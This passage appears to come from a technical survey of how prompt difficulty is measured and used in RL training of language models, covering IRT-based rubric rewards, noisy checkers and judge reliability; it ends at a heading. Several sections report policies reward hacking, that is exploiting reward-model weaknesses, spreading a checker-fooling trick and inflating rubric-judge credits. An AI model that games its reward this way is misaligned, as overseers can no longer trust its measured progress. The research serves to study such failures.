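An open-ended prompt has no right answer and therefore no pass rate. In *On the Role of Difficult Prompts in Self-Play Preference Optimization*, Xiao, Kim and colleagues (2025) measure difficulty by mean reward instead. They had a model write ten answers to each of about 61,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, scored the answers with a Skywork reward model, and treated the prompts with the lowest mean reward as the hardest. For training, they sampled five answers to each prompt and used the best and worst as a pair for DPO.

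The table compares training on the hardest quarter of prompts with training on the same number of prompts from the rest. The figures are length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, and the figures for easier prompts are averages of three random samples.

| Starting model | Before training | Hardest quarter | Easier prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-SFT | 18.1% | 24.2% | 29.5% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | 17.6% | 26.0% | 28.6% |
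| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.8% | 34.3% | 34.8% |

Training on the hard prompts gave clearly worse results for the Tulu model but made almost no difference for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a stronger model of the same size. Xiao and colleagues conclude that a prompt can be too hard for a weak model but manageable for a stronger one. They also tried to improve the hard pairs by choosing the best of 20 answers instead of five, or by taking the better answer from a 70-billion-parameter model. Neither method did better than ordinary training on all the prompts.

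Removing the hardest 30% of prompts raised the Tulu model's win rate from 34.4% to 36.9%, while removing a random 30% lowered it to 33.5%. The 30% cut-off was the best of several tested on the same benchmark, so the true gain may be smaller. On Arena-Hard, the gain was only 0.6 points.

Mean reward is a doubtful measure of difficulty, because comparisons between answers to the same prompt don't determine how rewards compare across prompts. Xiao and colleagues partly address this problem by showing that a second reward model, trained on different data, ranked the prompts similarly. But low scores may also come from unclear prompts, as Yu's group found in *R.I.P.* If the hardest quarter contained many unclear prompts, it might hold back a weak model for reasons other than difficulty.

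#### Pre-PPO and the case for low-scoring prompts

Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, choose the low-scoring prompts that Xiao's group would remove. At ByteDance, they added five million prompts to an existing set of one million, but this brought no improvement in PPO training.

Their reward model compares each answer with a reference, which is a known correct solution for reasoning tasks and the best of several sampled answers for other tasks. A score of 0.5 means the two are equally good. The policy scored above 0.5 on about 90% of the new prompts, which would mean it usually beat the reference. But when the researchers read the answers, many of the high-scoring ones were worse than the reference and had exploited weaknesses in the reward model. This problem was more common and more severe at higher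 scores.

The Pre-PPO method adds only the lowest-scoring 10% of the new prompts to the original million. It first adjusts the scores within each subject area, so that an area with low scores overall doesn't supply most of the prompts. The selection used a 25-billion-parameter model. Training a model with about 150 billion parameters on the combined prompts raised its average score on a difficult set of tests from 34.0 to 35.1. For the smaller model, keeping 20% or 50% of the new prompts gave worse results than keeping 10%. The main comparisons don't include a random 10%, so part of the benefit could come from adding fewer new prompts rather than low-scoring ones.

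The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because their scores measure different things. Pre-PPO compares an answer with a reference for the same prompt, so a low score is evidence that the policy could do better on that prompt. Xiao's group compares raw rewards across prompts, so a low average may just reflect the topic. The models also differ greatly in size, and the gap in Xiao's results disappeared with a more capable model. Finally, Pre-PPO mixes the hard prompts into a large, varied dataset, whereas the worst results in Xiao's table come from training on hard prompts alone.

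The spread of the rewards might be a better guide than their average. Bae and colleagues show that if rewards follow a bell curve, the divergence from the ideal policy is exactly the variance divided by 2β². But in *R.I.P.*, a wide spread was one sign of an unclear prompt. GRPO also removes the spread by dividing by the standard deviation. Two answers that score 2.00 and 2.01 get the same credits as two that score 0 and 3, even if the first difference is only noise in the reward model. Exact ties are rare with a reward model, so a prompt can seem to provide a learning signal even when its answers are equally good.

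### Curricula that made no difference

Choosing prompts and ordering them are separate decisions, and the evidence that ordering helps is much weaker. *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard* (2026) compared several easy-to-hard curricula with random order on deductive logic problems and found no consistent benefit for any model or dataset, with either GRPO or supervised fine-tuning. The differences between curricula were negligible compared with the effect of training itself.

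*Understanding Curriculum Learning in Large Language Models via Cross-Difficulty Optimization Dynamics* (2026) compared three schedules on three tasks, and each schedule won once.

| Task | Measure of difficulty | Curriculum | Mixed | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku | Number of blank cells | 0.205 | 0.190 | 0.164 |
| Maths word problems (iGSM) | Number of reasoning steps | 0.350 | 0.390 | 0.353 |
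| Programming (KodCode) | A GPT model's pass rate | 0.580 | 0.582 | 0.607 |

Other attempts had similar results. Xiao and colleagues' Tulu model had a win rate of 33.8% when trained from easy to hard, compared with 34.4% in random order. When Shi and colleagues raised difficulty at a fixed rate, training reached the same accuracy sooner than ordinary PPO in three of six set-ups and later in the other three. Their adaptive difficulty target was faster in all six, so the benefit seems to come from matching difficulty to the policy rather than from the order itself.

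Theory may explain why curricula help only sometimes. *Provable Benefit of Curriculum in Transformer Tree-Reasoning Post-Training* (2025) proves, for a simplified kind of reasoning task, that a curriculum saves samples only if the combined difficulty of its stages is no greater than that of training directly on the final task. Difficulty here depends on how rarely the starting model produces a correct chain of reasoning.

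Suppose a policy solves the final task once in 1,000 attempts. Training on that task directly then takes about 1,000 answers per success. If three easier stages each raise the policy's success rate on the next stage to one in ten, a success at each stage takes only about ten answers, or 30 in all. But if the policy already solves the final task 30% of the time, it needs only three or four attempts per success, and the stages are unnecessary. Training on one stage also has to help with the next, and Kordi's results suggest that it often doesn't when the steps in difficulty are large.

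Prompts can also be ordered by how reliable their rewards are. Shen and colleagues started with programming tasks, which automatic tests can check, then added mathematics and finally everything else. With the smaller model, programming scores passed the baseline's peak within 1,000 steps. With the larger model, adding this ordering to Pre-PPO improved programming and science scores by about a point each, but raised the overall average by only 0.3 points.

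## Using difficulty and discrimination to score rubric criteria

A rubric, or list of yes/no criteria, lets trainers reward open-ended answers that no checker can mark. For the necklace question, one criterion might be that the response considers the recipient's taste. An AI judge gives a verdict on each criterion, and the trainer combines the verdicts into a single reward, usually by adding up points. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* treats the criteria as items and replaces the points total with an IRT estimate of the response's quality.

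### How the verdicts become a reward

Milad Yazdani and colleagues call their method Rubric Response Theory (RRT). A training step works as follows:

1. The policy writes eight responses to each of 32 prompts.
2. The judge, GPT-5.5, checks every response against each criterion in that prompt's rubric. If a criterion describes a mistake, avoiding the mistake counts as a pass.
3. A small network reads the prompt and the criterion and predicts the criterion's difficulty b and discrimination a.
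4. For each response, the algorithm finds the quality z that best explains its verdicts. GRPO uses z as the reward.
5. The network takes one small training step that makes the observed verdicts more probable, given the estimated qualities. This keeps the difficulties up to date as the policy improves.

In step 4, the best z is the one that maximises

(sum of the log-probabilities of the response's verdicts) − z²/2

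The last term comes from assuming that quality follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Without it, a response that passed every criterion would get an infinite reward.

The network is needed because each rubric belongs to one prompt, and eight verdicts are too few to estimate a criterion's difficulty and discrimination. The network's predicted difficulties had rank correlations of 0.38 to 0.48 with the criteria's actual failure rates on four datasets. The agreement is only moderate, but it shows that a criterion's wording contains some information about its difficulty.

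### Why the shape of the curve matters

RRT does not use the logistic curve. With that curve, the best z solves

Σ aG = Σ aσ(a(z − b)) + z

where the sums run over the criteria and G is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. The right-hand side is the same function of z for every response to the prompt, and it rises with z. The response with the largest Σ aG therefore gets the highest reward, and Σ aG doesn't contain the difficulties. They can change the size of the gaps between rewards but not the order of the responses.

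RRT instead uses the cumulative Gaussian curve, which approaches 0 and 1 much faster. This makes it much more surprising when a response passes a criterion whose difficulty is far above the response's quality, or fails one far below it, so these results move the quality estimate further. Suppose a rubric has three criteria with difficulties −1, 0 and 1, all with discrimination 1, and three responses each pass two of them.

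| Easy (−1) | Medium (0) | Hard (1) | Logistic reward | Gaussian reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | Pass | Fail | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Pass | Fail | Pass | 0.30 | 0.37 |
| Fail | Pass | Pass | 0.30 | 0.25 |

The response that fails the easy criterion gets the lowest Gaussian reward, even though it passes the two harder ones. The Gaussian curve gives the most weight to criteria whose difficulty is far above or far below the response's quality, rather than simply giving more credit for harder criteria.

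In extreme cases, a response can outrank one that passes more criteria. If one criterion has a difficulty of 4 and the other two have a difficulty of 0, passing only the hard one earns 0.78 and passing the other two earns 0.76. This didn't happen when Yazdani and colleagues compared the two curves on medical and science prompts with every discrimination set to 1. Among pairs of responses that passed the same number of criteria, the Gaussian curve gave different scores to the two responses in 83% of the medical pairs and 39% of the science pairs.

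The drawback is that a judge's mistake on a very easy criterion can lower the reward a lot. Such mistakes seem rare, since the judge's verdicts differed from the majority of three repeated verdicts only 1.3% of the time.

### Results for trained policies

The main experiment trained Qwen3.5-4B on four datasets. The table shows the average share of rubric criteria that the policies' responses satisfied.

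| Reward used in GRPO | Criteria satisfied |
|---|---|
| None (before training) | 71.0% |
| Rubric points | 73.4% |
| Points adjusted for how much verdicts vary (POW3R) | 74.3% |
| RRT, network fixed | 74.6% |
| RRT, network updated during training | 75.1% |

RRT outperformed rubric points by 1.7 percentage points. On the medical and science datasets, it gained 2.8 to 5.6 points on every group of criteria that the original policy failed at least a quarter of the time. Its responses were also shorter than those of the policy trained on rubric points.

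However, each condition had only one training run, so we don't know how much of the 1.7 points is due to chance. The advantage also disappeared with other policies. RRT scored 0.2 points below rubric points on Qwen3.5-2B and 0.1 above on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

#### Judging half of the criteria

Judging takes longer than any other part of a training step, so RRT can also choose which criteria to judge. It uses adaptive testing, treating the eight responses as respondents taking the same test. For each remaining criterion, RRT calculates the Fisher information at each response's estimated quality and adds up the eight values. The judge then checks all eight responses on the criterion with the highest total, and RRT updates its estimates before choosing the next one.

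With half of the criteria judged, the policy scored within 0.1 points of ordinary GRPO with all of them judged, and training steps on the medical and science data were 24% to 29% shorter. But the comparison with ordinary GRPO understates the loss from judging fewer criteria. With a fixed network, RRT reached 74.6% when it used every criterion. Judging only half, chosen by Fisher information, lowered the score by about 1.2 points, while choosing half at random lowered it by 1.6. Fisher information therefore improved on random choice by only about 0.4 points, again with one run per condition.

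#### Criteria that every response passes

In RRT's experiments, between 52% and 81% of criteria had the same verdict for all eight responses. When every response passes a criterion, *RuACT* (2026) uses a language model to propose more detailed versions of it and keeps up to three that some but not all of the current responses pass. This selection rule is the same as keeping prompts with a pass rate strictly between 0 and 1, and it needs no IRT.

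### Putting different queries on one scale

For search results, *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* uses shared criteria to supply the common scale that comparisons within a single query can't provide. An AI judge first compares the documents found for each query, which gives every document a Bradley–Terry score. It then checks each document against five criteria that are the same for all queries, from whether the topic is relevant to whether the treatment is thorough. The chance that a document with score s passes a criterion is

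σ(a(τs + α − b))

where a and b belong to the criterion, while the scale τ and offset α belong to the query. Suppose a document with a score of 3 has an even chance of passing "directly answers the question" on one query, but on another query this takes a score of 5. The model then shifts or stretches the scores until both documents have the same calibrated value.

Schmidt, Crisostomi and colleagues checked the results against the grades of 46 people. The correlation between a query's average score and its average human grade rose from 0.54 to 0.80. Simply standardising the scores within each query reduced agreement with the human grades. On one group of datasets, the correlation between documents' scores and human grades, pooled over all queries, was 0.64 for raw scores, 0.52 for standardised scores and 0.83 for calibrated scores.

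They suggest using the calibrated scores as a reward in reinforcement learning, but tested them only on document ranking. In GRPO, the offset and scale would make no difference by themselves, because computing advantages within each group removes both. Calibration would be more useful for choosing prompts by mean reward.

### Testing the judge with graded responses

All these methods depend on the judge. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, test judges that give ratings, for example from 1 to 5. They use the graded response model, which extends the two-parameter model to ordered ratings:

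P(rating of at least k) = σ(a(θ − b_k))

Each rating above the lowest has its own threshold b_k. The respondents are the texts being rated, each with quality θ, and the items are four versions of the judge's instructions: the original, one with typing errors, one with extra line breaks, and one with some words replaced by synonyms.

Two measures summarise the judge's consistency. The first is how much estimated quality varies among texts that received the same rating, which should change by no more than 10% between versions of the instructions. The second is the share of the variation in estimated quality that reflects real differences between texts instead of measurement error, which should be at least 70%.

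None of the seven judges met both standards on every task. When rating helpfulness on HelpSteer-2, GPT-4o passed, with 8% and 84%, while the smaller GPT-4o-mini failed, with 30% and 67%. When GPT-4o rated how natural a dialogue sounded, more detailed instructions reduced the first figure from 28% to 10%, and asking it to reason step by step reduced it to 1%. These models are now old, but the remedies may still apply.

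Choi and colleagues acknowledge that these two measures, like consistency checks on human raters, do not detect a steady bias such as a preference for long answers. A second stage compares judges with human raters, but only on ratings, not on choices between two responses.

### How much discrimination adds

RRT provides the clearest test of whether estimating discrimination is worthwhile. Yazdani and colleagues hid one verdict at a time, estimated the response's quality from its other verdicts, and predicted the hidden one. Each score below is the chance that a method gives a randomly chosen pass a higher predicted probability of passing than a randomly chosen fail, so guessing scores 50%.

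| Prediction method | All criteria together | Within each criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the response's other verdicts | 69.3% | 65.8% |
| Criterion's predicted parameters only | 74.1% | 50.0% |
| RRT with discrimination fixed at 1 | 79.4% | 65.8% |
| RRT with learned discrimination | 79.5% | 65.8% |

Learning the discriminations improved the first score by 0.1 points. On one of the four datasets, RubricBench, it lowered the score from 77.2% to 76.6%. Difficulty was much more useful because it helps predict which criteria a typical response will pass.

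The last column compares responses on the same criterion, which is closer to what GRPO needs to rank responses to one prompt. RRT, with or without learned discriminations, did no better in that comparison than a plain average of the other verdicts.

Other results are slightly more favourable to discrimination. Learned discriminations raised the score from 86.4% to 87.1% when the quality estimate included the verdict to be predicted, but this is weaker evidence because the estimate already used the answer. In another test, the researchers corrupted some of the judge's verdicts and counted the pairs of responses that stayed in the right order. At the highest level of corruption, applied to all verdicts, RRT beat rubric points by 2.0 percentage points with estimated discriminations and by 1.3 with discriminations of 1. However, those estimates came from 48 responses per prompt, six times as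 many as a training step provides.

Discrimination was also a poor guide to which criteria to judge. The researchers measured how many criteria each selection rule could skip while its credits kept a 95% correlation with those from full judging. Random selection could skip 10%, selection by discrimination alone 13%, and adaptive selection by Fisher information 21%. On two of the four datasets, discrimination alone was no better than random selection.

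The policy runs don't show whether varying the discriminations helps, because no run combined the network's difficulties with discriminations fixed at 1. The runs with fixed discriminations used difficulties based on pass rates and scored about the same as ordinary GRPO. RRT's gain over those runs could therefore come entirely from better difficulty estimates.

The search experiments are consistent with the ablation. Fixing the discriminations at 1 raised the error in predicting verdicts on new datasets by only 1.1% to 2.4%, probably because the criteria discriminated about equally well. On one group of datasets, four of the five discriminations were between 0.94 and 1.17, so the peak information from the most discriminating of these four is only about 1.5 times that from the least discriminating.

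Prompts may differ more than criteria do. In the search model, 1/τ corresponds to a prompt's slope in the Bradley–Terry model, and it ranged from about 0.4 to 1.2 across the middle 90% of queries. Although some of that threefold spread is estimation error, it suggests that discrimination, which is of little use for well-written criteria, may be more useful for a mixed collection of prompts, some of them unclear.

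A prompt's estimated discrimination may also not carry over when the prompt is reworded. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) compares estimates for the same benchmark questions in different languages. For a set of maths problems, discrimination estimates had an average correlation of only 0.10 between languages, and language pairs ranged from −0.07 to 0.28. The paper concludes that discrimination depends on details of the wording. Noisy estimates would also lower the correlation, so the true agreement may be higher.

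#### Discrimination is not importance

A criterion about formatting can separate good responses from bad ones very well and still matter little to the user. *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026) therefore estimates weights from importance, so that several minor criteria can't outweigh factual correctness. RRT doesn't use the points assigned by the rubric's author, and it assumes that all the criteria reflect one shared quality. That assumption fails if a rubric rewards both detail and brevity.

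RRT also assumes that, for responses of a given quality, passing one criterion doesn't change the probability of passing another. Criteria with similar wording don't quite meet this assumption, and they can count the same strength twice. No weighting can make up for an aspect of quality that the rubric leaves out. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) treats this as a separate problem, called low coverage, and warns that policies can exploit it.

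### What choosing prompts would require

These methods select or weight criteria, make scores comparable or test judges, but none of them chooses prompts. To choose prompts in the same way, a trainer would have to treat each prompt as an item and each model as a respondent. The eight responses in an RRT group would then be eight attempts by one respondent, so the trainer would also need responses from a panel of other models.

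The prompts would need a common scale too. RRT assumes the same distribution of quality for every prompt, so if the policy fails most of a rubric, it rates the criteria as hard. It can't distinguish a hard question from a strict rubric. A few criteria shared by all prompts, as in the search experiments, would help if the judge applied them equally strictly to a gift recommendation and a proof. Alternatively, the same panel of models could answer every prompt.

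RRT's medical rubrics have about 30 criteria, so judging one response from each model in a 60-model panel would take 1,800 verdicts per prompt. Calibrating 1,000 prompts would take 1.8 million verdicts, about twice as many as the best medical RRT policy used in training. Predicting the parameters of new prompts from their text could reduce that number, but the network would still need calibrated prompts to learn from.

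The trainer would then have to show that including the discrimination parameter improves the policy. That would require several training runs with each of three selection methods: choosing prompts by difficulty and discrimination, choosing them with all discriminations set to 1, and choosing those with a pass rate near 0.5.

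## Errors when a proxy reward judges difficulty

Trainers usually compute a prompt's pass rate, mean reward or reward gap from the same proxy reward that later grades the policy's answers. A mistake in the proxy can therefore make a prompt look suitable and then reward wrong answers to it.

Selection also concentrates these mistakes. Suppose 5% of the prompts in a pool have a checker so lenient that they appear to have a pass rate of one half, although the policy never solves them, and 20% of the other prompts really are of medium difficulty. A filter for medium difficulty keeps both kinds, so the share of prompts with a lenient checker rises from 5% to 21%.

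### Offsets in mean reward

Comparisons between answers to the same prompt don't determine that prompt's average reward, so two reward models can fit the same labels and still rank prompts differently. Suppose one of these models scores three answers to the necklace question and three to a question about tax law.

| Prompt | Scores | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Necklace | 3, 2, 1 | 2 |
| Tax | 1, −1, −3 | −1 |
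| Necklace, with 5 subtracted from every score | −2, −3, −4 | −3 |

The tax question has the lower mean reward, so it counts as the harder of the two. If a second reward model scores every necklace answer 5 points lower, the necklace question counts as harder instead. In a real dataset, these constant offsets may depend on a prompt's topic or style, so a trainer who keeps the quarter of prompts with the lowest mean reward may mostly be selecting by topic.

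*Poolwise* (2026) measured how much of the variation in scores lies between prompts rather than between answers to the same prompt. On the validation set of HelpSteer2, this share was 34% to 64% for six reward models, and was estimated at −1%, effectively zero, for human ratings. People therefore rated the answers to different prompts about equally on average, while the reward models scored the answers to some prompts much higher than the answers to others. On the older HelpSteer dataset, the share was 26% for human ratings and 45% to 65% for 18 scoring models.

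These offsets are partly informative. On HelpSteer, a prompt's average model score correlated with its average human rating at 0.40 to 0.58. *Poolwise* also found the prompt-level information useful for its own task, selecting answers from a pool that mixes prompts. Subtracting each prompt's average score removes this information along with the arbitrary part, and leaves every prompt with a mean of zero.

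Reward-model training can fix the constants by convention. *Helping or Herding?* (2023), which combines the scores of several reward models, adds a small penalty on the squared sum of the two rewards in each labelled pair. This pulls each pair's average reward towards zero and makes different reward models easier to compare. But the penalty applies to hard and easy prompts alike, so the policy's mean reward measures how its answers compare with the labelled ones, not how hard the prompt is.

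Comparing answers to different prompts would determine the constants. Sun, Shen and Ton show that these comparisons also have larger expected reward gaps than comparisons between answers to the same prompt, which should make the labels more reliable. But the extra gap comes from differences between the prompts' average rewards, and the human ratings on HelpSteer2 suggest that these differences can be close to zero.

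*RLPR* (2025) rewards the policy according to the probability it gives a known reference answer after writing out its reasoning. Some reference answers are easy to guess, so for each question the method subtracts the probability of the same answer without reasoning as a baseline. For example, reasoning might raise the probability from 0.60 to 0.70 on one question and from 0.05 to 0.30 on another. The raw scores make the first question look easier, but reasoning added 0.25 on the second and only 0.10 on the first. Pre-PPO's comparison with a reference answer has a similar purpose.

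To check for offsets, a trainer can compare the topics and formats of the lowest-scoring prompts with those of the whole pool, then ask people to rate a few dozen answers from each group on a fixed scale. If the groups differ in topic but get similar ratings, the ranking probably reflects offsets.

### Pass rates from a faulty checker

An automatic checker avoids the problem of offsets, but it makes mistakes of its own. Let p be the true pass rate, f the share of wrong answers that the checker accepts (its false-positive rate) and n the share of right answers that it rejects (its false-negative rate). Then

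observed pass rate = p(1 − n) + (1 − p)f = f + Jp, where J = 1 − f − n

J is 1 for a perfect checker and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to correctness. It is negative if the checker is more likely to accept a wrong answer than a right one. The table applies the formula to a filter that keeps prompts with pass rates of 0.3 to 0.7.

| True pass rate | False positives | False negatives | J | Observed pass rate | Result |
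|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 0% | 0.5 | 50% | Keeps a problem the policy never solves |
| 50% | 0% | 80% | 0.2 | 10% | Drops a problem of ideal difficulty |
| 90% | 0% | 50% | 0.5 | 45% | Keeps a problem the policy has almost mastered |
| 30% | 50% | 100% | −0.5 | 35% | Keeps a problem with a wrong answer key |

In the first row, only wrong answers receive positive credit, even though the problem appears maximally useful. In the last row, the observed pass rate falls as the policy gets better at the problem.

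Moderate errors can also stop a filter from working. If f and n are both 20%, the expected pass rate is 20% for a problem the policy never solves and 80% for one it always solves. A filter that keeps pass rates of 20% to 80% would then exclude prompts only by chance.

If the error rates are known, the true pass rate is (observed pass rate − f)/J, but dividing by a small J magnifies the sampling error. For the problem in the second row, the pass rate observed in 16 answers has a standard error of 0.075, which the correction raises to 0.375, too large to be useful. The error rates also differ between prompts, so a correction based on dataset averages may be wrong for any one prompt.

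#### How often checkers err

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports that errors of this size are common. Rule-based checkers, which compare a final answer with a key, rarely accept wrong answers but often reject right ones because of their format or notation. They recognised 86% to 93% of correct answers in mathematics but only 35% to 58% in general science. At those rates, a science question that the policy solves 90% of the time would have a measured pass rate of 32% to 52%.

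Language models used as checkers tend to make the opposite mistake, accepting wrong answers. One accepted 33.6% of the wrong answers on MATH-500, a maths benchmark, and rejected 16.2% of the right ones. If those error rates held for every problem, a problem the policy never solves would show a pass rate of about 34%.

Errors can depend on difficulty too. A model that judged answers without a reference rejected 49% of the correct ones in the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% in the easiest. With that checker, a problem solved 20% of the time can appear to be solved 10% of the time.

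#### When noise only slows learning

Two prompts with the same observed pass rate can differ greatly in how much they teach. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, calculate that GRPO gives a right answer more credit than a wrong one by an average of

J / √(q(1 − q))

where q is the observed pass rate. For a problem solved half the time, a perfect checker gives a difference of 2. A checker that makes each kind of error 40% of the time also reports a pass rate of 50%, but the difference is only 0.4, so the policy learns from each answer about a fifth as fast. A filter would rank the two problems equally.

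The theory predicts that accuracy eventually reaches the same level as with clean rewards whenever J is positive. If J is zero, the policy drifts, and if J is negative, it gets worse until it fails completely. Rad and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model on Python tasks with artificial reward errors and saw it improve when J was above zero and get worse when J was below zero.

The prediction that noise only slows training assumes that the checker's errors depend only on whether an answer is right, and it leaves out the usual penalty on drift. Gupta and Joshi conclude that with such a penalty or a fixed training budget, random errors also lower the final accuracy. False positives did more harm than false negatives. In the Python experiments with J at 0.3, the model scored 14.6 when most errors were false positives, 16.0 when most were false negatives, and 20.8 with clean rewards.

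#### Tests that accept the same wrong program every time

Real checkers make the same errors repeatedly, so the errors don't average out over training. If a set of tests misses a bug, it accepts every program with that bug. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) studies the effect by training a small coding model on 250 programming tasks with two sets of tests. The original set has about three tests per task, and the replacement has about 105.

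Before training, Zhang sampled 16 programs per task from the untrained model and calculated what share of the programs that passed the original tests failed the replacement tests. This audit took little compute, and its results had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the share of rewards that went to such programs during training. On tasks where the audit found a problem, 46% of the rewarded programs failed the replacement tests, compared with 2% on the other tasks.

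The original tests raised the training reward by 8.4 points compared with the replacement tests. But policies trained with the original tests scored only 0.2 points worse on unseen tasks than policies trained with the replacements, and the statistical upper limit on that difference was 0.75 points. The share of undeserved rewards did not grow over the 400 training steps.

This is good evidence that leaky tests can be fairly harmless, at least for models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters over a short run. But Zhang trained on all 250 tasks, so the experiment didn't test the effect of filtering for medium pass rates, which could raise the proportion of leaky tasks. The stricter tests were also imperfect. When Zhang examined all 2,821 rewarded programs that had failed them, only 48% were clearly wrong. Many of the others failed because of faults in those tests.

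#### The dispute over wrong labels

Some studies have suggested that wrong labels or rewards barely reduce a model's accuracy. Shao and colleagues reported in 2025 that a model trained entirely on wrong labels came within 5% of the accuracy of one trained on correct labels. When Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards on 40% of questions, their model reached 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% without the reversals.

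Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, rechecked Shao's dataset and found that 16.4% of the supposedly wrong labels were correct. Some problems had several valid answers, and in others the software had failed to recognise the same answer in a different format. They removed these labels and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the remaining 12,769 problems. The model's accuracy was 8.5 to 10 points lower than when it was trained on correct labels, and no better than when it was rewarded only for correct formatting.

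They found similar harm from ordinary human mistakes. In a sample of 600 questions that ask for a database query, 62% had faulty labels, and correcting them raised the accuracy of five models by 5.7 to 12.1 points.

Gupta and Joshi attribute the conflict with Lv's result to the kind of error. Lv's group reversed rewards at random, whereas the wrong labels in Zhu and Kang's experiment were mistakes the model itself tended to make. Random errors can also do harm, since a Llama model collapsed when Lv's group reversed the rewards on 30% of questions.

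Both kinds of error can mislead a filter. Zhu and Kang's model earned 149% more reward on the wrong labels than on the correct ones, because it could easily reproduce its own mistakes, so the mislabelled problems would look much easier than they were. Reversed rewards are harder to notice because they turn a pass rate of 40% into 60%, and a rule that favours pass rates near one half treats the two alike.

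A trainer can check for all these errors by examining accepted and rejected answers separately, since the two samples reveal different mistakes. In *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, Ray (2026) suggests starting before any training by giving deliberately faulty answers to a lenient and a strict version of the checker and inspecting the disagreements.

### Different scores for equally good answers

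Reward models can also make a prompt look informative by giving different scores to equally good answers. *Discretizing Reward Models* (Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a prompt that asks for a winner at Wimbledon in 2019. A reward model from Skywork gave −1.3 to Novak Djokovic, who won the men's singles, and −19.3 to Robert Farah, who won the men's doubles. Jack Sock, a wrong answer, got −18.8, slightly more than Farah.

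Under the Bradley–Terry model, a gap of 18 points makes "Djokovic" practically certain to be preferred to "Farah". A rule that selects pairs with wide reward gaps would therefore choose this pair, and one that selects prompts with widely spread rewards would choose this prompt. An IRT fit could make a similar mistake. If the more able reward models in a panel and the labels both favored famous names, the pair would get a high discrimination even though neither answer is better.

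Viswanathan and colleagues measure two properties of a reward model. Discriminative ability is the chance that the model scores the better of two unequal answers higher by more than a set tolerance. This is different from discrimination in IRT. Specificity is the chance that the model gives two equally good answers scores within that tolerance. The table shows the results on a part of RewardBench 2 where prompts can have several correct answers.

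| Reward model | Discriminative ability | Specificity | Discriminative ability after grouping | Specificity after grouping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V1 | 99.2% | 42.4% | 97.4% | 52.5% |
| Skywork V2 | 98.1% | 45.2% | 96.0% | 50.4% |
| GRM | 97.0% | 41.4% | 82.6% | 78.5% |
| ArmoRM | 93.3% | 35.4% | 85.4% | 56.0% |

All four models nearly always scored the better answer higher, but they gave clearly different scores to equally good answers more than half the time. Benchmarks that contain only pairs in which one answer is better would not reveal this problem.

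High reward variance may not be a good reason to choose a prompt. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) uses the variance of rewards on a prompt to measure how well a reward model separates the policy's likely answers. Tripling every reward makes the variance nine times as large, so the paper normalises rewards before comparing reward models. But normalisation can't show whether the variance comes from differences in quality. Viswanathan and colleagues argue that variance helps training when it separates better answers from worse ones, but that variance among equally good answers gives the policy something irrelevant to learn.

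In one experiment, most of the reward models' training pairs contained one answer that followed the instructions and one that didn't. In the other 10% or 20%, both answers were equally correct, and the preferred one hedged more. The policy first improved at following instructions, then learned to fill its answers with words like "possibly" and got worse at the task.

#### Grouping answers before scoring them

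To remedy this, they group answers whose scores probably differ by less than a set amount. They estimate how uncertain each score is by running the reward model four times on the answer, randomly switching off 2% of the model's units each time. Each group gets a whole-number reward according to its rank. If all the answers to a prompt fall into one group, GRPO gives them no credit, and a filter would drop the prompt.

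Grouping improved the trained policy by more than one standard deviation in 10 of 24 comparisons and made no significant difference in the other 14. It lengthened training by about 15%. All these runs used the same starting model.

Grouping also merges some answers that really differ, as the last two columns of the table show. It probably can't remove a consistent bias either. If a reward model gives hedged answers higher scores in all four runs, its estimated uncertainty will be low and the groups will stay apart. A more direct check is to write several equally good answers to a sample of prompts, including simple rewordings, and compare the differences in their scores with the gaps that the selection rule looks for.

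### Feedback between selection and training

The errors described so far would occur even with a fixed policy. During training, the policy also learns which mistakes earn a reward, and its new answers then determine the next difficulty estimates.

Suppose the policy can't solve a problem but fools the checker with a trick in 2% of its answers. Training on other problems where the trick works makes it more common. Once the trick appears in 30% of answers, a filter that keeps problems with pass rates from 30% to 70% starts to select this problem, and the policy gets more practice at the trick. Above 70%, the filter drops the problem as too easy. The rising pass rate makes it look as if the policy has learned to solve a hard problem, although it has never solved it.

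#### Rubric judges

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, observed how errors grow when an AI judge checks answers against a rubric. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and science questions with either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. Three frontier models then checked the criteria that the judge had newly marked as met since the previous checkpoint, and a new credit counted as wrong if all three rejected it.

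With the weak judge, the share of wrong credits rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With the stronger judge, the share stayed between 15% and 28% and didn't rise. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, the policy trained with the weak judge improved until step 200 and had lost a quarter of that improvement by step 450.

An audit before training would have underestimated the problem. On the untrained model's medical answers, only 10% of GPT-4o-mini's verdicts credited a criterion that most of the frontier judges rejected. The judge typically erred by passing answers that met only part of a criterion, crediting things the answer didn't state, or accepting a related point instead of the required one. A curriculum that advances when rubric scores rise would count these errors as progress.

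A stronger judge doesn't correct a poor rubric. Even with the stronger judge, frontier models given the rubric favoured the trained policy, while those that judged overall quality without it favoured the starting model. The trained policy's answers were more complete but less accurate and less concise.

#### Harder tasks and more cheating

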